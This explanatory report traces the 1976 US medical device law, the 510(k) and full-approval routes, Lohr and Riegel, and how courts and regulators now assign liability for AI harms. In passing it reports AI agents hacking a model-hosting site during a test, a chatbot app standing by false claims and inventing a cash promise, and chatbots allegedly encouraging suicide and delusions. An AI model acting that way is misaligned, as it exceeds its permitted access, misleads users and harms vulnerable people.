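California passed a law in 1970 requiring approval before sale, and by 1976 there were 13 state statutes on medical devices. Congress therefore faced both a scandal and a growing patchwork of state rules. The House report is good evidence that the Dalkon Shield and the lawsuits over it influenced the 1976 act, but concern in the early 1970s about catheters, heart valves, defibrillators and pacemakers also influenced it.

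### The transition rules of 1976

The act sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, must meet general rules, including those on labelling. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet special controls, which can include performance standards and monitoring after sale. Class III devices, such as heart valves and pacemakers, sustain life, are substantially important in preventing harm to health, or may present an unreasonable risk of injury, and lighter rules cannot give reasonable assurance of their safety. A new Class III device needs premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

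Applying the 1976 act's requirements to every device at once would have left hospitals short of devices, so Congress based transition rules on the date the act became law, 28 May 1976.

Devices already on sale when the 1976 act passed could stay on the market. Even a Class III device needed no approval if its type had been sold before the act, until the FDA issued a regulation requiring approval for that type. The act set no firm deadline for those regulations.

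Devices that the FDA had been regulating as new drugs went straight into Class III, the strictest category, which required full approval. An existing drug approval counted as a device approval. This rule codified the practice that the court had upheld in *AMP*. As a result, a surgical thread that the FDA had classed as a drug needed full approval, while a pacemaker that it had not classed as a drug could remain on sale unreviewed. Manufacturers could ask the agency to move a product to a lower class. The FDA later moved nylon sutures to Class II.

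New devices could avoid full approval if they were "substantially equivalent" to a type already on the market before the 1976 act. Without this exception, companies with older devices would have had a monopoly while their competitors waited for approval, and patients would have waited for improved versions. The manufacturer notifies the FDA before selling the device, under section 510(k) of the amended 1938 act, and the agency "clears" the device if it agrees that it is equivalent. Cleared devices can serve as the comparison for later ones, so a chain of comparisons can lead from a current product back to one that nobody ever tested for the FDA.

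### Decades on the easier path

The FDA couldn't work through the older Class III types as quickly as Congress had expected, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). A full approval took its staff an average of 1,200 hours and a 510(k) review about 20. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 Class III devices introduced since the act had entered the market as equivalents. In 1990 the House reported that 80% of new Class III devices were still entering that way.

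Congress amended the law that year and told the FDA to decide, for each older Class III type, whether to lower its class or require full approval. The work took another quarter of a century. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had cleared 228 Class III devices through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007. The FDA did not require full approval for pacemaker leads, the wires that carry the signal to the heart, until 2012. It began requiring it for external defibrillators in 2015 and for metal-on-metal hip implants in 2016, 40 years after the 1976 act.

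In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, reviewed 510(k) at the FDA's request and advised replacing it. Its committee reasoned that comparing a new device with an older one cannot show that the new one is safe if nobody has assessed the older one. The committee did not claim that cleared devices were generally dangerous, and it thought the available information was too poor to tell. It wanted the FDA to stop adjusting 510(k) and design a new system that would check devices before and after sale. The FDA replied that it did not want to abolish the process. Fifteen years later, most devices that need a review still reach the market through 510(k).

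### Why clearance leaves injury suits open

The 1976 act forbids states to impose any "requirement" on a device's safety or effectiveness that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements. This pre-emption clause plainly displaced state approval laws such as California's. Whether it also blocked injury claims was much less clear, because a jury that finds a design negligent is in effect requiring the manufacturer to change it.

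Lora Lohr, who depended on a pacemaker, received one in 1987 with a Medtronic lead that the FDA had cleared in 1982, within two months of the company's notice. The pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She sued Medtronic in Florida for negligence and strict liability, and the company argued that the 1976 act had pre-empted her claims.

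The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1996, explaining that clearance is concerned with "equivalence, not safety". The FDA had not required the lead to have any particular design, so a Florida jury could find the design defective without contradicting a federal requirement. The FDA had warned Medtronic in its letter that clearance was not official approval and that suggesting otherwise would be misleading. Congress had meant 510(k) to let new devices compete on the same terms as older ones, whose manufacturers could be sued.

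Lohr's claims about manufacturing and warnings also survived, because the federal rules on those subjects applied to nearly all devices and did not address this one specifically. The justices added that a state may award damages for breach of a duty that matches a federal requirement, since this gives the company another reason to obey federal law. Lawyers call claims for such damages "parallel" claims.

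### Why full approval blocks most of them

In 1996, shortly after a heart attack, Charles Riegel had an operation to widen an artery. His doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter that had received full FDA approval two years earlier. The label warned against using it in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery but survived. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law.

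Eight of the nine justices ruled for Medtronic in 2008. The FDA had reviewed the catheter's design, manufacture and label, and the company could not make changes affecting safety without the agency's permission. The approved specifications were therefore federal requirements for that device, and a jury verdict that the catheter should have been safer would have imposed a different one. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that juries are also badly placed to judge such designs because they see the injured patient but not the patients helped by a riskier but more effective device.

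Parallel claims survive, but they are narrow. Suppose the FDA has approved a catheter with a certain wall thickness. A patient can sue the manufacturer if the factory made the wall thinner than that and it burst. If the factory followed the specification and the specification was the problem, the patient can't sue the manufacturer. A claim against the doctor remains possible, and in Riegel's case it might have been the better one.

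The justices disagreed about whether Congress had wanted this result. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, pointed out that the act's purpose was to protect consumers and that Congress had known about the Dalkon Shield suits without suggesting that it meant to end such suits. She thought the pre-emption clause was a response to state approval schemes like California's. John Paul Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority, because he thought the word "requirement" covered court-made duties whether or not Congress had foreseen it. The majority replied that the text was clear and that Congress had most likely been concerned about patients who would go without new devices if juries in 50 states could judge them. Research on implants gives some support to the idea that lawsuits discourage innovation, but as Stevens noted, nothing in the act's history shows that Congress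 had adopted it.

Stevens's account fits the evidence best. On that view, a clause meant to displace state approval laws also displaced much of the right to sue, another interim rule, largely because of accidental wording. The FDA's support for Medtronic is weak evidence against this, because the agency had changed its position. In 1997 its former chief counsel had written that approval and state liability usually operated independently and that each protected consumers. Members of Congress introduced bills to reverse *Riegel*, but none passed.

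Two recalls illustrate the difference for patients. In 2010 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled a metal hip implant that the FDA had cleared through 510(k), and in 2013 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of American claims. Medtronic recalled a defibrillator lead in 2007 because it could fracture. The lead had gone through full FDA approval, and in 2009 a federal judge dismissed the patients' suits under *Riegel*. Medtronic still settled for $268 million in 2010. The injuries differed, so pre-emption explains only part of the gap between the settlements, but DePuy's patients had the stronger bargaining position.

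### What this means for AI devices

The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, about 96% of them through 510(k), according to Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The share was the same at the end of 2025, when AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reported 1,376 510(k) clearances among 1,430 devices. Around three-quarters of AI devices are for radiology, where they typically help to read scans.

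| Route | What the FDA checks | AI devices | Claims over design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to a device already on sale | 1,553 | Generally open (*Lohr*) |
| De Novo | Safety of a new type with low to moderate risk | 40 | Not settled by the Supreme Court |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of this device | 21 | Mostly blocked (*Riegel*) |

If cleared software misses a patient's tumour, the patient can therefore sue the developer under state law, and the developer can't defend itself by saying that the FDA approved the design. The answer is less clear for De Novo devices. The FDA reviews their safety and sets special controls for the new type, so the review resembles full approval more than clearance does, but those controls usually leave the manufacturer more freedom over the design than full approval would.

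Such a patient may find little evidence about how well the software works. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and three had been studied for effects on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Manufacturers may hold unpublished tests that this search could not find. Lunde attributes the lack of trials partly to the reliance on comparison with older devices, weak financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials across many hospitals.

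By Mesko's count, none of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess the risks of devices that use it, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The answer will affect liability as well as safety. If the FDA required full approval for an AI that diagnoses patients, *Riegel* would protect the developer from most claims over the approved version. If it used De Novo or 510(k), patients would probably keep more of their rights to sue. Developers might still prefer a lighter route, because they revise AI models often and a company with full approval needs the FDA's permission for changes that affect safety.

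### What happens when patients sue over software

Few courts have ruled on injuries involving medical AI, so researchers have studied injuries from software more generally. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and analyzed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases followed three patterns.

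In some cases, software for managing care or equipment failed. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a confusing screen in a drug-management program allegedly led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't, and the court let the claim proceed. In other cases, a doctor relied on a program's advice. In *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), a heart-screening program classed a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The remaining cases concerned software inside a device, such as an infusion pump that delivered a fatal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed it incorrectly.

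*Sampson* is the closest of these cases to an AI diagnosis. The claim against the doctors could go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the program's result or reached the right one themselves. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence agreement left the final decision to the doctors. A contract between two companies therefore worked as an interim rule, helping to decide who was liable to a patient who had no say in it. In the Estonian case, by contrast, Bolt's app terms failed to protect it.

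Claims against developers often fail because they don't identify a specific design flaw, which courts tend to require. Showing that the software gave a wrong answer isn't enough. A specific flaw is hard to identify in ordinary code and harder in a machine-learning model, whose errors may have no single identifiable cause. In most US states the claimant must also show that a safer design was reasonably available. The EU's highest court, by contrast, has accepted that a pacemaker can be defective because its product group fails abnormally often, without proof of a fault in the individual device. A similar approach to software would let a patient rely on error rates, if someone had measured them.

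Claims against doctors have different weaknesses. Courts judge a doctor by what a competent colleague in the same specialty would have done, and no court has squarely decided how AI changes that standard. Models also perform better for some groups of patients than others, so it can be hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted a result for a particular patient.

Mello and Guha note that courts don't seem to distinguish AI from traditional software, so a ruling about a badly designed screen may also govern a diagnostic model. Graham saw the same problem in early analogies based on similar form. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law firm's more recent overview, still finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers.

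Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate while many developers are competing for their business. A contract can make the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for misuse, and can require the developer to carry insurance. These terms would be sensible for the hospital. They may also help a patient if the developer would otherwise be unable to pay, but they would not let the patient bring a claim that the law bars.

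Chinese cases follow the same pattern. *A review on legal issues of medical robots* reports that courts there treat a surgical robot as the surgeon's tool, and that patients sue the hospital rather than the robot's developer. Many Chinese hospitals have since adopted the language model DeepSeek. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* found no lawsuits over its use, and discusses whether such a system is a "doctor" or a "tool". If it counts as a medical device, Chinese product liability rules could apply to its developer as well as the hospital.

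### When the AI acts as the doctor

All these rules assume that a doctor makes the final decision. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) uses an economic model to ask how liability should work when an AI diagnoses and prescribes by itself. The answer depends on the medical record, which here means any evidence a court, insurer or regulator can use, such as the AI's inputs, warnings, prescriptions and follow-up instructions.

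Suppose an AI prescribes a drug for high blood pressure and the patient later has a stroke. The AI may have chosen the wrong dose, the patient may have stopped taking the pills, or the disease may have progressed despite good treatment. With a detailed record, a court can tell these apart and make the developer pay when the AI was at fault, which gives the developer the right incentive to be careful.

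If the record contains only the prescription and the stroke, no rule works perfectly. Making the developer pay for every stroke encourages it to improve the AI, but compensates patients who ignored the AI's instructions, which in the model weakens their reason to follow them. Making the developer pay for none removes that incentive to improve the AI. Depending on what the record can include, the best rule may be no liability, strict liability, negligence, a division of fault, or protection for developers who follow set practices.

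Chan argues that when an AI's mistake and a patient's missed pills both contribute to harm, the law should consider how much each party's conduct added to it, rather than look for one true cause. The *Benavides* jury similarly divided fault between Tesla and the driver, though a jury's percentages are much rougher than the measure in the model.

The worry about patients seems overstated for serious illness, since hardly anyone would risk a stroke in the hope of compensation, but the problem of evidence is real. Chan points out that developers design the record as well as the AI, and could use it to protect themselves, for example by issuing so many warnings that the patient always appears to have ignored one. A hospital's paper notes posed less of this risk because the company being sued did not write them.

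*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) offers a partial remedy from existing case law. When a party fails to preserve or disclose information under its control, a court may infer that the information would have hurt its case. A developer that deleted its logs would then be worse off than one that kept them. It is less clear that courts would draw the same inference against a developer that never collected the data, so a regulator may have to specify what an AI doctor must record.

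Berz also addresses what doctors should do when an AI is more accurate than they are on average. Some legal scholars expect that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use the more accurate system. Berz thinks accuracy alone should not decide this, because a model that is better on average can still be systematically wrong about a minority group. In Berz's view, hospitals should first validate the system and be able to explain its results, and the clinician should remain legally accountable. This rule is reasonable if doctors have the time and information to question the AI. If they merely sign off on its decisions, they would be answering for a system that other people designed, as Uber's safety driver did in Tempe.

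## How are courts and regulators assigning responsibility for AI harms now?

Courts and regulators have applied ordinary law to AI harms and have mostly looked first to the company that offers the system to the public. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a case-by-case record of the dockets, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. Companies have lost smaller cases over false statements and settled several of the most serious cases.

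### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and professionals. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to the app and attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that this led to his suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

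In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. Her order therefore decided which arguments Garcia could pursue, but not what caused her son's death.

Florida takes its strict liability rule from the 1965 *Restatement*, which gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and one rejected a mother's claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that its design had distracted the driver. Conway applied the same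 distinction to Character.AI. The app is a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and chatbots that imitate human habits like typing pauses, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations.

That distinction will be hard to maintain. Garcia also complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and Conway reasoned that these could harm Sewell only because of the alleged design defects. Lawyers could trace almost any harmful output to a design choice in the same way, so the exception for ideas would cover very little.

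The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law against selling to young men. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech." The defendants had compared their chatbots to video game characters and social media without explaining how they were alike. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to a language model.

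The free-speech group FIRE argued in a brief that Conway had overlooked the consequences for free expression and broken with established First Amendment law. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, is also critical, partly because the defendants' First Amendment role is unclear if they claim to be neither listeners nor publishers. FIRE's objection is strong for the text itself, since someone who reads a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule receives information whether or not a person wrote it. The objection is much weaker against a claim that the app should have checked its users' ages.

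The order's treatment of Google could matter to companies that supply AI to others. Google neither made nor distributed the app, but Garcia alleged that the founders first built the underlying model at Google, which later supplied specialised computing the app needed to run. Conway let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a defective component. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted, because its staff had researched the dangers of such models. She contrasted this with an earlier case about Twitter, whose services were open to everyone and not tailored to the wrongdoers, so an ordinary cloud contract would probably not be enough to support such a claim.

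None of this reached a jury. The parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, and Garcia dismissed the case on 15 October and cannot refile it. Moen reports that at least one other family's suit ended in the same "global settlement", which covered numerous claimants. The terms are not on the docket. On 12 October the company filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said it hoped to sell the business and would otherwise wind down the platform. The settlement left the main legal questions open, as the one after the Tempe crash did.

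### The suits against OpenAI

Those questions are now before the courts hearing claims against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate 12 of the claims and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Most blame one model, GPT-4o (Tech Justice Law Project, *Case Update*). The court calls the proceeding *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), but the title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

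Some claims come from people who never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Each estate has sued, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, and OpenAI has failed to stop his estate's suit (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

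In her order, Conway rejected Garcia's theory that the company had a special duty towards Sewell, like a hospital's duty to a patient in its custody. She relied instead on a general Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, must take reasonable care. That rule could also help the Florida State plaintiff, but foreseeability will be harder for her to establish because the crime was another person's deliberate act.

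Image generators pose the product question differently because the output itself is the injury. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that xAI's chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued the developer, not the users. She combines defective-design and failure-to-warn claims with claims for emotional distress and breach of privacy (National Law Review, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, 2026). A federal judge in California has refused to pause a separate proposed class action over such images or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Under Conway's approach, the plaintiffs in these cases would need to argue that the missing safeguard is part of the design.

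### Who answers for a chatbot's false statements?

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline did not allow later claims and refused to pay. Christopher Rivers decided the case for British Columbia's small-claims tribunal in February 2024. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), he understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that its website gave the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

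Air Canada was the deployer in that case, and the false answer concerned its own fares. In June 2026 a Munich court considered false claims about other companies. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The software had confused them with other companies and made connections that none of the linked pages contained. The publishers wrote to Google but did not get an adequate response. Techdirt's *liability* page reports that the court then temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims and held that the summary was Google's own content, not a list of search results.

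According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. Because the publishers had already complained to Google, a narrower rule requiring search companies to act once they know of a falsehood might have led to the same result. The broader ruling would matter most to someone who had not yet complained. The order was not Germany's first of this kind, since a Hamburg court had barred xAI in September 2025 from repeating a false claim its chatbot made about a campaign group.

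Schneier, a security expert, thinks companies should be liable for their AI systems as they are for their employees, since otherwise they could escape liability by replacing staff with software. He calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. That figure is too high because it assumes a summary for every search, and most errors defame nobody, but even a tiny share of them could lead to many claims. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

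American plaintiffs have found defamation harder to prove. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false statement that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia state judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader who had seen OpenAI's warnings would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown that the company was at fault, and that he had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

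Other American claims have ended without a ruling on the law. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its AI had falsely connected him with the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on bias in its AI. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because its search engine had presented him and a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name as one person. In 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent his claim to private arbitration.

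In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court set out a standard of care in a case reported in January 2026. A user had asked an AI app about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the app generated text standing by the information and promising to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that the AI could not make a promise on the company's behalf because it was not a legal person and the company had not authorised it to.

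The Hangzhou judges treated the app as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. They held that a developer must strictly screen out unlawful content but doesn't have to guarantee that every answer is accurate. It must also warn users clearly about the technology's limits and use common industry measures to reduce errors. This developer had displayed warnings, and its software looked up documents before answering. The user also failed to show any loss. Neither side appealed.

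The Hangzhou standard is close to negligence, but its reference to common industry measures is a weakness. If every developer did little to prevent errors, they could all meet the standard. Courts elsewhere often treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as decisive, which is the better approach while the custom is still forming.

The rulings conflict over whether a warning protects a company, partly because the facts differed. Moffatt spent money because he believed the chatbot, and the Munich publishers faced false claims on a public search page. In Walters's case in Georgia, the only reader did not believe the answer, and in Hangzhou the user showed no loss. The Munich publishers also sought an order to stop the statements, which does not require proof of fault under German law, whereas Walters sought damages. An American court could well decide differently if someone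 had lost a job because of a false answer.

### Can a software vendor be liable for an employer's decision?

The University of Florida paper *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* observes that discrimination law has better-established rules than defamation or free speech law, where AI raises questions about authorship and intent. The dispute in *Mobley v. Workday* is over who discrimination law applies to. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

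American law prohibits discrimination by employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it only sold software. In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let Mobley's main claims proceed. She found he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, which could make Workday their agent. Selling a program that only sorted applicants by criteria an employer typed in would not make a company an agent. Lin wrote that distinguishing software decision-makers from human ones would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She rejected Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

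In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the age-discrimination claim. The group could be very large, because Workday had said its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications over the period. Her approval was preliminary, and Workday can ask her to reverse it after the parties exchange evidence. She has not decided in either ruling whether the software disadvantages older people.

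A change in federal enforcement has also made the case more important. In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting the argument that Workday could be liable. In 2025 it told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group without proven intent to discriminate. Mobley's surviving claims allege disparate impact, so job applicants with similar complaints now depend more on private lawsuits.

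### Which rulings bind other courts

| Case | Ruling | Status | Binds other courts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* (Florida, 2025) | Most claims may proceed | Settled and dismissed | No |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California, 2026) | Suits coordinated | Pending | No |
| *Moffatt* (British Columbia, 2024) | Airline must pay | Decided | No |
| Google's AI Overviews (Munich, 2026) | Temporary injunction | Provisional | No |
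| *Walters* (Georgia, 2025) | Judgment for OpenAI without trial | Decided | No |
| *Mobley* (California, 2024 and 2025) | Main claims may proceed; others may join | No decision on discrimination | No |
| AI app's false answer (Hangzhou) | Judgment for developer | Final | No |
| AI agents and hacking law (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | A person, not the agent, does the accessing | Decided on appeal | Yes, within its region |

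The only appeals court in the table is the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states. In August 2026 it held that, under the federal hacking law, a person gains access to a computer when an AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, does so. According to Techdirt's *negligence* page, this leaves the harder problem of deciding which person is responsible. If an agent breaks into a company's systems, the candidates include the user who gave it the task and the developer that built it. The question is pressing because OpenAI's agents recently hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test.

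A ruling can persuade other judges even if it does not bind them. Conway relied on the Lyft decision and on a magistrate judge's recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr. The parties ended the Grindr case before the trial judge decided whether to adopt the recommendation. Other judges may now rely on Conway's order in the same way, although no trial tested Garcia's allegations and no appeals court reviewed the order.

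### Regulators acting under consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI-specific statute. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in an investigation into possible breaches of consumer law. CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Subpoenas and demands for testimony are ways of gathering evidence, and neither company has been found to have broken the law.

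State attorneys general have gone further and sued. Florida filed a case against OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states, including Arizona, Iowa and Montana, followed on 14 October. The eight filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, and poor tax advice. The states also object to the collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Moen found no ruling in any of these cases by late October.

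To prove deception, a state mainly needs to show that OpenAI's safety claims were misleading. A family suing over a death must usually prove that the chatbot caused it, which is the hardest part of a private injury case. A state also doesn't need a victim with the money or willingness to sue, and the arbitration terms that ended Battle's lawsuit against Microsoft would not ordinarily bind a state that never agreed to them. If the nine states win, they could obtain fines and court orders that change the product for everyone within their borders. But their courts could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

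The main weakness of regulatory enforcement is that it can leave victims with little or no compensation. Florida's consumer protection act excludes claims for personal injury or death, so winning a case under it would not compensate a bereaved family. The FTC cannot usually fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on deception, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2021 it cannot go straight to court for refunds in most such cases. When regulators recover money, the sums can be small. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 under an FTC settlement that became final in 2025. In 2023 the EEOC obtained $365,000 for more than 200 job applicants whom a tutoring company's software had rejected because of their age, or less than $1,825 each on average.

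When Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the law automatically paused most private suits against it. States can usually keep enforcing their consumer laws against a bankrupt company, but they cannot collect a fine outside the bankruptcy case.

A lawsuit can get compensation directly to the victim, and in an emergency it can also be faster. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Her lawyer said the judge did in less than one business day what OpenAI had refused to do for months.

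Lawsuits also let injured people demand a company's internal documents. AI companies have warned publicly about the dangers of their technology, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect plaintiffs to use those warnings to show that harm was foreseeable. Companies can reply that the warnings show they were careful. VandeHei and Allen predict that company lawyers will press for less candour, which would deprive regulators and users of useful information. A settlement before trial may keep the documents from the public, but a state has more reason than a private plaintiff to insist on publishing what it finds.

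Florida's attorney general is also pushing for a law that would make AI companies pay victims when their chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The existing consumer act gives the state little power to require such payments.

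## Who bears the loss while the rules are unsettled?

A loss stays with the person who suffered it unless a court, an insurer or a company moves it to someone else. Compulsory motor insurance moves the loss fairly quickly for most road crashes, even when the car was driving itself. No comparable scheme exists for AI software, so people harmed by the software must win a lawsuit or a settlement, and few have done so. Since January 2026, American liability insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from their coverage, which could leave smaller companies unable to pay when they lose a lawsuit.

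### Why victims claim late or never

In the United States, an injury lawyer usually takes about a third of what the client wins and pays the costs until then. Suppose a chatbot's bad tax advice costs someone $9,000, and a lawyer thinks the odds of winning are even. The lawyer's expected fee is about $1,500, which probably won't cover an expert to examine the model. The Air Canada passenger could bring his claim cheaply in a small-claims tribunal, but he only needed to show what the chatbot had told him.

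People with the same complaint can share costs in a class action if a court finds their claims similar enough, but terms of service often require each customer to go to arbitration alone. *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from the R Street Institute, lists both obstacles and concludes that many AI claims will never reach a court. The institute opposes governing AI through lawsuits and gives no figures specific to AI. It also asserts that lawyers and administration absorb 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on injury litigation. A 2022 study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is often at odds with plaintiffs' lawyers, put the figure at about 47 cents, which still makes litigation an expensive way to compensate victims.

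Claimants who do reach court must explain what went wrong inside the software. Lior (2024) writes in *Holding AI Accountable* that developers often say they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision, which makes it hard to show that they should have foreseen the harm. She proposes that courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact malfunction. That would help claimants, but they would still have to prove that the AI's output caused the injury.

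Lior also suggests market-share liability as a remedy for people who cannot tell whose AI harmed them. In 1980 California's highest court let women injured by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, claim from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. The analogy is loose because the manufacturers all sold the same drug, whereas AI models differ.

Confidential settlements, like those over the Tempe crash and Character.AI, leave the next claimant without a ruling or any idea of what the case is worth. Secrecy about the injuries themselves probably matters too. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected reports of problems with about 100 types of medical device in an undisclosed database. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that whether such reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of litigation, presumably because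 lawyers could spot a pattern in the public ones. Few AI companies have to publish injury reports.

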